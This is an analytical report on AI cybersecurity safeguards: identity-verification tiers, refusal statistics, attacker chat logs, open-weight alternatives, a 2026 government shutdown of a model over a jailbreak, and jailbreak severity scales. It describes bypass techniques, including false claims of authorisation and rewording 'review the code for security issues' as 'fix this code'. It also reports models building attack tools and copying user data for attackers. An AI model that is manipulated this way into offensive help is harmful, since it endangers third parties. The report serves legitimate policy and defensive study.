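| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Attack tests on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

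All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2. An independent researcher approved for Defense Access can therefore use Anthropic's strongest public model with fewer blocks. OpenAI doesn't yet offer individuals fewer blocks on its strongest models.

An individual needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, student cards and digital driving licences. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, and attest that it protects its accounts properly.

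Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. A testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report or reference from a recent client. A company's own testing team must show that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This comes closer than an ID check to verifying that a test is authorised, though Anthropic still relies on the company to tell the truth about each test.

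Members must accept data retention, though organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and those waiting for a higher tier can use a lower one if they qualify.

Approved users can still be blocked. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in all tiers, and warns that its filters may still stop permitted work by mistake. It can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Under the earlier single-tier programme, a September approval email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limited access to one organisation's account and the uses described in the application. A tester who took on a different kind of work could therefore lose access without doing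 anything malicious.

### Verification for biologists

Anthropic's biology filters still apply to users approved for cybersecurity work. Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. In August, Anthropic was still setting it up with the US government but had enrolled the first participants, according to *Expanding support for scientists*. In September, the technology vendor IntuitionLabs described the program as invite-only. Life scientists can now apply, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but they are subject to the usual 30-day data retention, from which cybersecurity customers are offered a temporary exemption.

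OpenAI has a similar scheme, *Trusted access for biology research*, which requires a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A university virologist could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a retired one with the same knowledge and no institution would struggle.

Biology programmes depend on institutions because nobody can consent to the risk of a dangerous virus on behalf of everyone it might infect, whereas the owner of a computer network can agree to an attack on it. A laboratory's safety rules and oversight are the nearest substitute for that consent. OpenAI therefore considers biosafety and security controls in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some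 researchers doing beneficial work.

### The case for checking identities

Defenders have the most to gain from verification, because filters interrupt them far more often than other users. It lets them prove who they are instead of typing a claim anyone could make. The benefit could be large. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time Anthropic began expanding the project from about 50 organisations to about 200. Defenders still had to repair those flaws, but they could hardly have started if a filter had stopped them from searching.

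Verification also makes misuse riskier for the user. A banned user would need another identity to get back in, and investigators would know whom to look for. A stated purpose makes misuse easier to spot. If a hospital's security team has said it will test its own network, a sudden interest in a foreign bank stands out.

A provider that knows who its users are can restrict some of them instead of everyone. With identity checks already in place, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans in June instead of withdrawing it from everyone. But it would first have had to collect identity documents from millions of people who had no interest in hacking, which is a lot to ask in preparation for one unusual order.

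### Privacy and stolen accounts

According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, the data a user may hand over includes a scan of an ID, a photo or video, and a template of their facial geometry. An outside company, Persona, collects this data for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, such as during an appeal. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* reports that Anthropic had not disclosed how long Persona may keep the documents, and that US authorities could lawfully request them.

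If face data leaks, users can't change their faces the way they would change a password. This risk matters especially to researchers who investigate governments or criminal groups, and who may have worked under pseudonyms for years to avoid being identified. The provider would know both their legal names and what they were investigating.

Looser safeguards also make a stolen account more valuable, because the thief gets the owner's permissions and appears in the logs under the owner's name. Providers therefore ask for much stronger login security than usual. From 15 December, Anthropic will require Defense Access users to log in with a method that resists phishing, and will stop letting them connect their software with long-lived keys, which thieves can copy.

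These measures protect against outsiders but do much less about an employee who lends a friend access or decides to commit a crime. OpenAI forbids resale and sharing, but it can only enforce that ban when it detects a violation. Screening can also fail through the company's own errors. OpenAI admitted to a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologised, but the users had to apply again with no guarantee of regaining access.

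### Who gets left out

A student under 18 can't join Daybreak, however skilled they are. A hobbyist may not want to buy a security key and a subscription to ask a few questions. New testing firms have a harder problem. Anthropic asks smaller firms without a recognised credential for evidence of recent client work, but a new firm may need the tools to win its first clients. It can start with Defense Access, though that tier doesn't cover penetration testing.

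Access also depends on where people live. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that it could be forced to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible, since a government could order a local security firm to hand over its account. But a hospital in the same country faces the same ransomware as hospitals elsewhere, and its staff have no control over their government.

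Anthropic works with the US government to review every organisation that seeks Specialized Access. A power company outside the US may therefore need the US government's approval before it can use the best available model to test its grid.

Providers can help some of these people without vetting each one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting a user steer the model directly. A security product can instead run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a suggested repair or an alert, so the customer can't ask the model for an exploit. A small business could use such a product without employing any security experts. The product is less useful to a researcher with a new idea, who needs to ask questions that its designers didn't expect.

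### The power to choose

These programmes give two or three companies much influence over who may do security and biology research. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic must separately approve each service that a security firm wants to sell using its looser access, and it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Both companies sell their own security tools, so they are deciding what some of their competitors may build.

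A critical post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's scheme to the checks banks run on customers. Banks also verify identity, learn what normal activity looks like and examine riskier customers more closely. The post questions whether Anthropic is acting out of concern for safety or to protect itself from liability for future attacks. It could easily be both, since the same checks might serve either purpose. But governments require banks to run these checks and supervise how they do it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI largely write their own admission rules.

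Even a careful identity check can leave a user's intent unclear, and intent is the hardest thing to determine. Anthropic banned some scientists over possible weapons research, and it couldn't have learned from an institutional email address what they intended.

Like a filter, verification can reject honest people and approve attackers. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them attackers, and the provider turns away nine of the attackers and 10% of everyone else. It rejects 999 honest people and approves one attacker, who now has looser safeguards than before. To judge a real programme, outsiders would need to know how many applicants it rejects, who they are, and how often approved users turn out to be abusing their access. Neither Anthropic's programme page nor OpenAI's Daybreak help articles give these counts, though Anthropic's page does give target times. The Glasswing totals show only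 how many partners Anthropic accepted.

### Do ordinary users get looser defaults?

Verifying some users could make it easier for a provider to keep restricting everyone else. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests for help with penetration testing: 9,000 from professionals, 990 from students and hobbyists, and ten from attackers, so one in 1,000 is malicious. If the professionals move 8,000 of their requests to verified accounts, the malicious share of the remaining 2,000 rises to one in 200. The provider now has more reason to block the students, even though their requests haven't changed. It also hears fewer complaints, because the professionals with the most influence have what they need.

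The record so far is mixed. Anthropic made two large improvements for unverified users in 2026, cutting biology fallbacks in August and allowing everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities in September. Both came from better filters or changed rules, before it opened Mythos to applicants, so it evidently didn't use verification as an excuse to leave the defaults alone. But Fable still blocks penetration testing and professional biology, which the verification programmes offer.

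For many people the remaining difference is small. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. A chemist whose work resembles that test would gain almost nothing from getting verified, but a virologist's work could be very different from the test, so these scores are little help in estimating what she would gain.

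OpenAI said in May that it expected access to broaden as its checks improved. It has since given Red organisations much more access, but Blue users have kept their looser safeguards only on older or less capable models. They get fewer refusals than other users on GPT-6 Sol, but the same safeguards as everyone else on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. This is consistent with OpenAI demanding stronger evidence as its models get better at hacking. If that continues, an identity check that is enough this year may not be enough next year, and individuals will increasingly depend on employers that can pass the organisational checks.

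Most people will never apply to any of these programmes. Someone who wants to know what a suspicious program did to their home computer won't buy a security key and send in a passport for one answer. Verification can help people who run into the filters every day, but for occasional users, providers still need filters that can tell a worried computer owner from an attacker.

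## Do the restrictions stop people who intend harm?

Filters, bans and identity checks burden honest users, which is easier to accept if these measures also hinder attackers. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. If the chatbot refuses and he gives up, the safeguard has prevented a crime. If he gets the program after a week of rewording his request, the safeguard has only made the crime slower and more laborious. His failed attempts might still lead the provider to his account and the rest of his gang, so a safeguard can help detect an attacker it doesn't stop. Or he might get the ransomware from an open-weight model he downloads, in which case the provider has only moved the crime to another product.

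Providers' figures rarely cover all four effects. A provider can count its refusals, but it usually can't see what users do after they leave.

### Ten tries at GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, OpenAI reports. Astra's rate sounds close to a solid barrier, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt has the same 8.5% chance of success, whatever happened before, the chance that ten in a row all fail is 0.915 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 41%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 59% of the time. (The match with Sol's refusal rate is a coincidence.)

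| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, Astra | Chance of at least one success, Sol |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 3 | 23% | 79% |
| 10 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 93% | Almost 100% |

On the same assumption, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra and between two and three to get past Sol. Astra's higher refusal rate means a patient attacker needs roughly five times as many attempts, which delays the attack more than it prevents it.

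The comparison with Sol probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built the test from prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat its past models, so Sol was bound to do badly. On the high-risk biology prompts in the same test, Sol refused only 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI says the older models' scores don't represent how they perform in ordinary use. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which is some evidence that Astra can resist attacks it wasn't trained on. Prompts written to defeat Astra might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

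Real attempts aren't independent either, so the calculation could be wrong in either direction. If Astra always refuses a particular prompt, sending it ten times is no better than sending it once. But someone who learns from each refusal may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first, and a jailbreak that works can be reused, so later requests may succeed immediately.

Account monitoring can limit how many attempts a person gets. If OpenAI closed an account after three refused jailbreaks, an attacker's chance of success would fall from 59% to 23%. With four accounts he would have 12 attempts and a 66% chance, so the benefit of closing an account depends heavily on how hard it is to open another. Such a strict rule would also close the accounts of many innocent people. OpenAI's stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts are milder than closing them. They can also make each later attempt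 less likely to work, which this calculation ignores.

The 91.5% figure is for the model alone, and an attacker using the public product also has to get past the classifiers. Four private companies tested Astra with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though OpenAI showed them which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company says it then took steps against them. CNAS notes that government testers have found universal jailbreaks in leading models within hours or days. Those testers are unusually skilled, so the same work might take an ordinary criminal weeks, unless somebody shares a working jailbreak.

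SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, sent biology requests to Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones in real traffic, so most of the additional refusals would affect people who meant no harm.

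### What attackers' own logs show

In these tests, the attackers were people or programs working on OpenAI's behalf or with its cooperation. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, examines what real attackers typed. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex log prompts on the user's computer. Some attackers exposed these logs online by mistake, where Talos found them, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

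Talos concluded that the safeguards gave little protection. "Most of the time", the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos doesn't report how many requests it examined or how many the models refused, so its finding can't be turned into a success rate or compared with OpenAI's 91.5%.

The finding does not necessarily contradict the study of student defenders. Three 2024 models in that study refused more often when a prompt mentioned authorisation, but they still answered about 78% of such prompts. A plain claim of permission can make a model slightly more likely to refuse and still be enough to get an answer in most cases.

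Some refusals in the logs held. One model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, though the same operator got help in other conversations by claiming to own the site. Another operator, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, wanted a tool for flooding targets with traffic. The model built a basic version, then began treating the requests as suspicious and kept resisting improvements. Talos counts this as a failure because the tool already existed, but the resistance also delayed the operator, who understood little about programming and had to argue for every repair.

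The clearest example of displacement is a Spanish-speaking operator who wanted to find flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. He spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case his AI agent copied an app's database, with records of over 1,300 users, so the first model's refusals didn't protect those users.

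Talos also found that novices could produce working malicious tools but had trouble improving or using them, while experienced attackers built sophisticated systems. This is a problem for providers because the people who gain most from a powerful model are probably also the most able to get around its safeguards.

The sample has large gaps because it includes only people careless enough to expose their files. People who gave up after a refusal on the first day would leave little for Talos to find, and those who never tried because they feared a ban would leave nothing, so the logs tend to overrepresent people for whom the tools worked. For one operation, which collected data from 54 systems, Talos recovered the attacker's tools and instructions but no conversation, so there is no record of whether the model objected. The report also came out before Astra, so it has no evidence on how well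 the newer training works against criminals.

It's also unclear how many of these people were attackers. One log appeared to belong to a legitimate researcher, who had listed the systems he was allowed to test and collected more than 40 findings for a company's bug-bounty programme. Talos acknowledges that it often couldn't tell whether someone was working for a client or had invented one to get the model to comply. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection but that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support professionals. The models were right to accept any claims of permission that were true.

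The logs are good evidence that real criminals can get past safeguards without much ingenuity. Measuring prevention would require knowing how many other criminals failed, which the logs can't show.

### Bans and disrupted operations

Every prompt an attacker sends to a commercial chatbot gives the provider some evidence. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to spread criticism of the United States. The people running it asked ChatGPT to write and polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they thought about their own security. Having a record of these reports helped OpenAI understand the operation, while refusing to polish them would have achieved very little.

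Scams are similarly hard to filter, because a friendly message to a stranger looks harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to scam young men in Indonesia. In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a group in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, which could see a different part of the scam, and later passed information to other companies and the authorities.

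These reports show that providers catch some organised abuse, but not what share of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A higher number next year could mean more abuse, better detection or a decision to publish more cases. OpenAI also said then that attackers were using AI to do familiar things faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. It made that assessment before it released Astra, so the assessment is out of date.

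A ban also doesn't necessarily end an operation. The same report describes an influence campaign, probably from Russia, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. A separate Russian-speaking operator used several accounts while developing malware, and OpenAI (2025) banned the accounts after connecting them to criminal groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so no single provider sees all of it.

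Bans are even less effective when the accounts are stolen. Some people in the Talos logs appeared to be using accounts hijacked from companies instead of paying for their own. Closing such an account cuts off the company that owns it, while the thief switches to another. Sharing information with other providers and the police can do more than a ban because it can lead to the people misusing the accounts.

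### Moving to an open-weight model

An attacker who switches to an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak. GLM-5.2, a leading model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

An attacker who uses an open-weight model does get a weaker model than the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates the lag at six to seven months, based on a single score that combines cybersecurity tests (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160, while the strongest closed models had reached 171. GLM-5.3 scored between two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch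 Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result from different tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap was shorter for small, specific tasks and longer for attacks on whole simulated networks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap was roughly unchanged, although both open-weight and frontier models had improved. Kimi's weights became available in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

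Switching models doesn't have to cost more. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Many criminals can accept a weaker AI tool. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers have little need for newly discovered flaws because years-old ones still work well enough. Someone who breaks into neglected servers this way loses almost nothing by switching from Claude or ChatGPT to a weaker tool. The difference in capability matters much more to an attacker who needs a new flaw in a well-protected browser or bank.

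### Time for defenders, or a burden on people who follow the rules?

AISI calls the gap "preparation time". Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities from a model without safeguards. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and developers can repair 150 a month. Attackers would find 100 flaws left if open-weight models catch up after six months, or 400 if they catch up after four. Without restrictions, attackers could start on all 1,000 on the first day.

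The preparation time is useful only if safeguards keep attackers off the closed model and repairs reach users. If a claim of permission is usually enough to get past the safeguards, as Talos found, attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox repairs that were public, but not yet in users' browsers, into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A repaired flaw can therefore stay dangerous until people get the update, and the published repair may help an attacker find it.

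Critics think the restrictions mainly burden people who obey them. A penetration tester who respects Anthropic's terms has to apply for access and wait, while a criminal can download GLM and start immediately. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, hold a similar view. He interprets a warning from the agencies to mean that they no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities away from attackers.

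This criticism goes too far if it means that restrictions on the strongest models achieve nothing. When Uren wrote in June, the best open-weight model was still "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The criticism is much more convincing for routine work that any downloaded model can do.

Events after GLM-5.3's release could in principle help settle the argument. Nathan Lambert considered GLM-5.3 roughly as capable as Mythos had been in April, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of disaster. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked. A wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says he largely stands by his view but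 is nervous about it.

Selected defenders had spent months using Mythos to find and repair flaws before GLM-5.3 was released. The calm before October may mean that this head start worked, or that people had exaggerated the danger. The wave of flaws is ambiguous too, because it is partly a success when defenders find and disclose a flaw. To tell which explanation is right, someone would need to know how many of the flaws GLM-5.3 can find had already been repaired when it came out.

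The two readings also affect each other. In the example, 100 flaws remained after six months. If filters interrupt the defenders so often that they repair only 75 a month, 550 remain. Restrictions that block defenders as well as attackers delay attacks but leave defenders less able to use the delay, which is a strong reason to give defenders trusted access early. It is also a reason to review each block as open-weight models improve. Refusing to find a certain kind of flaw may protect people in April, but by October, when anyone can download a model that finds it, it may mostly hinder the people trying to fix it.

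## When does a jailbreak justify restricting a whole product?

In June 2026, everyone in the world lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considers minor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the US government's order as the first to explicitly limit the release of a leading AI model. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to do security work that its filters should have blocked.

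Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. Its filters are meant to stop the public from using the hacking abilities it shares with Mythos 5, so a reliable way around them would have been serious. Officials, Anthropic and outside experts disagree about whether Amazon had found one.

### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the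 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The caller cited a national security threat without explaining it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

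US officials treat giving a foreigner access to a controlled AI model as an export, even if that person lives in California. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked them all. Willison (2026) ran a script to see when Fable 5 would stop working, and lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

The order was a poor match for the danger officials described. Read literally, it barred a German engineer repairing a hospital's software from using Fable 5, but not an American criminal who knew the jailbreak. The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a way around Fable's filters gives nothing new to someone who already has that less restricted model.

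Concerns about Chinese access to Mythos might also explain the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials had these concerns, though it was unclear which organisation had gained access or how. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered an order that some officials already wanted.

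Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter.

### What Amazon's researchers typed

The most detailed public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. Anthropic asked her to review the report. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when asked to "review the code for security issues", but complied when asked to "fix this code". After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing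 whether the fixes worked.

Moussouris does not think this was a bypass. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and she argues that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Fortune (2026) presents her view slightly differently, saying she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

Anthropic's description of the output sounds a little more worrying than Moussouris's. The company says that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris writes of test scripts. Both may well be describing the same thing, since a common way to test a repair is to try the attack and see if it still works. She says in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* that people could turn the scripts into proof-of-concept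 code, a working demonstration of an attack, through a multistage process.

Accounts of the flaws also differ slightly. In its first statement, Anthropic called them previously known and minor, but Moussouris says the researchers had planted some. A model can't have memorised a flaw invented for the test, so finding it takes some skill, though perhaps not much.

Moussouris has the right expertise, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security professionals signed a letter calling for the government to rescind the order. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledges that the others hadn't read the report. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models, but it helps little in judging how serious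 the jailbreak was.

### Where the accounts conflict

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's fullest public account on X. He said that a trusted partner had reported the jailbreak, that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had refused to fix anything.

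| Question | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak unlock? | Mythos's full hacking abilities | Minor flaws that weaker models could find |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, Amodei would neither fix nor withdraw the model | No, and officials gave it no details to act on |
| How much warning did it get? | Officials spent hours asking it to cooperate | One call with a 90-minute deadline |
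| What was the evidence? | A report from a "highly credible trusted partner" | Only verbal evidence from the government, though Anthropic had read a report it believed was the basis |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. A senior official told Politico that the order came "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the written order, so both sides could be describing the same afternoon. But an official also told Axios that talks began early on Friday, which is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's version. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat.

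They agree that Anthropic argued the jailbreak was not serious. Anthropic may still have offered to fix it, but without a record of the calls, no one who wasn't on them can tell. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. If that is true, customers lost the product partly because officials disliked Anthropic's response, so the shutdown is weak evidence of how dangerous the product was.

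Amazon has avoided taking a public side. It said governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Jassy's reported worry about every leading model suggests he wasn't asking for action against Anthropic alone. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a good deal to lose from the shutdown.

All these accounts leave out useful facts. Axios and Fox Business do not name the five other companies. Fox Business says that those companies also found a workaround, but not whether it was the same one. Anthropic says it knew of only one potential jailbreak that anyone had shared with the government. It also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from those tests. CAISI belongs to the Commerce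 Department, so if it did think that of the old safeguards, the department's own experts had undercut the reason for its order.

### Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks

The dispute lasted so long partly because nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

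| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
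| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is several times as serious as the one below it. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a low one, and a 2 is much less than halfway to a 4 in seriousness.

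If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, however easy or well known it is. Without this rule, a harmless but widely known trick could get a high total from the other three criteria.

Assessors may raise the level set by the total but never lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has already revealed one very dangerous flaw, no repair is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. This rule stops a company from explaining away a high total, but the company can still choose low scores at the start.

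Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in logging software that an enormous number of programs use. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a particular line of text. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, and assumes that no other tool could find it then. The capability gain would be large, because the attacker would have a secret way into computers everywhere. If a jailbreak got the same answer from a model today, the gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be level 0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

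The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the alternatives have changed. Providers should therefore date each score, and a provider that restricts a product because of a level 3 jailbreak should rescore the jailbreak when a new open-weight model comes out. A technique can also become more serious if it still works on the provider's next, stronger model.

### What software security learned from scoring

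Anthropic borrowed the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) welcomes the draft but warns that CVSS has been a poor guide to action. A CVSS score measures how bad a flaw could be, but doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer can be reached from the internet. One study found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on those scores.

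A jailbreak score could fail in the same way. A technique that is a nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an AI agent that controls the shop's servers. Anthropic's four criteria don't cover which systems the model can access, so a business using the model would have to assess that itself. Resilient Cyber expects most businesses won't, because most never made that kind of assessment with CVSS.

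Resilient Cyber also questions whether the companies being scored should own the scale. It favors moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance and has been developing a broader scoring system for flaws in AI. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project, but the concern is reasonable, because Anthropic had a great deal to gain in June from a scale that gives a score of zero when other models can do the same thing.

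### CNAS's alternative, and the later industry proposal

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four criteria, which apply to weapons and other dangers as well as hacking. "Universality" resembles Anthropic's "breadth". "Unlocks" covers how dangerous the content is and whether people could already get it elsewhere. "Diffusion" is how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, which combines "discoverability" with part of what Anthropic calls "ease of weaponization".

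The fourth, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that lasts through a long conversation or hours of work by an AI agent. This addition is useful because a jailbroken agent might carry out most of an attack by itself. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a single-question jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agents within days.

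The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to do the scoring. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk. Depending on the result, the response could escalate from patching the jailbreak to making broader repairs, limiting access to verified users or cutting off the public. CNAS doesn't set numerical thresholds for these steps, so officials would still have a lot of discretion, but they would at least have tested the jailbreak before acting on it.

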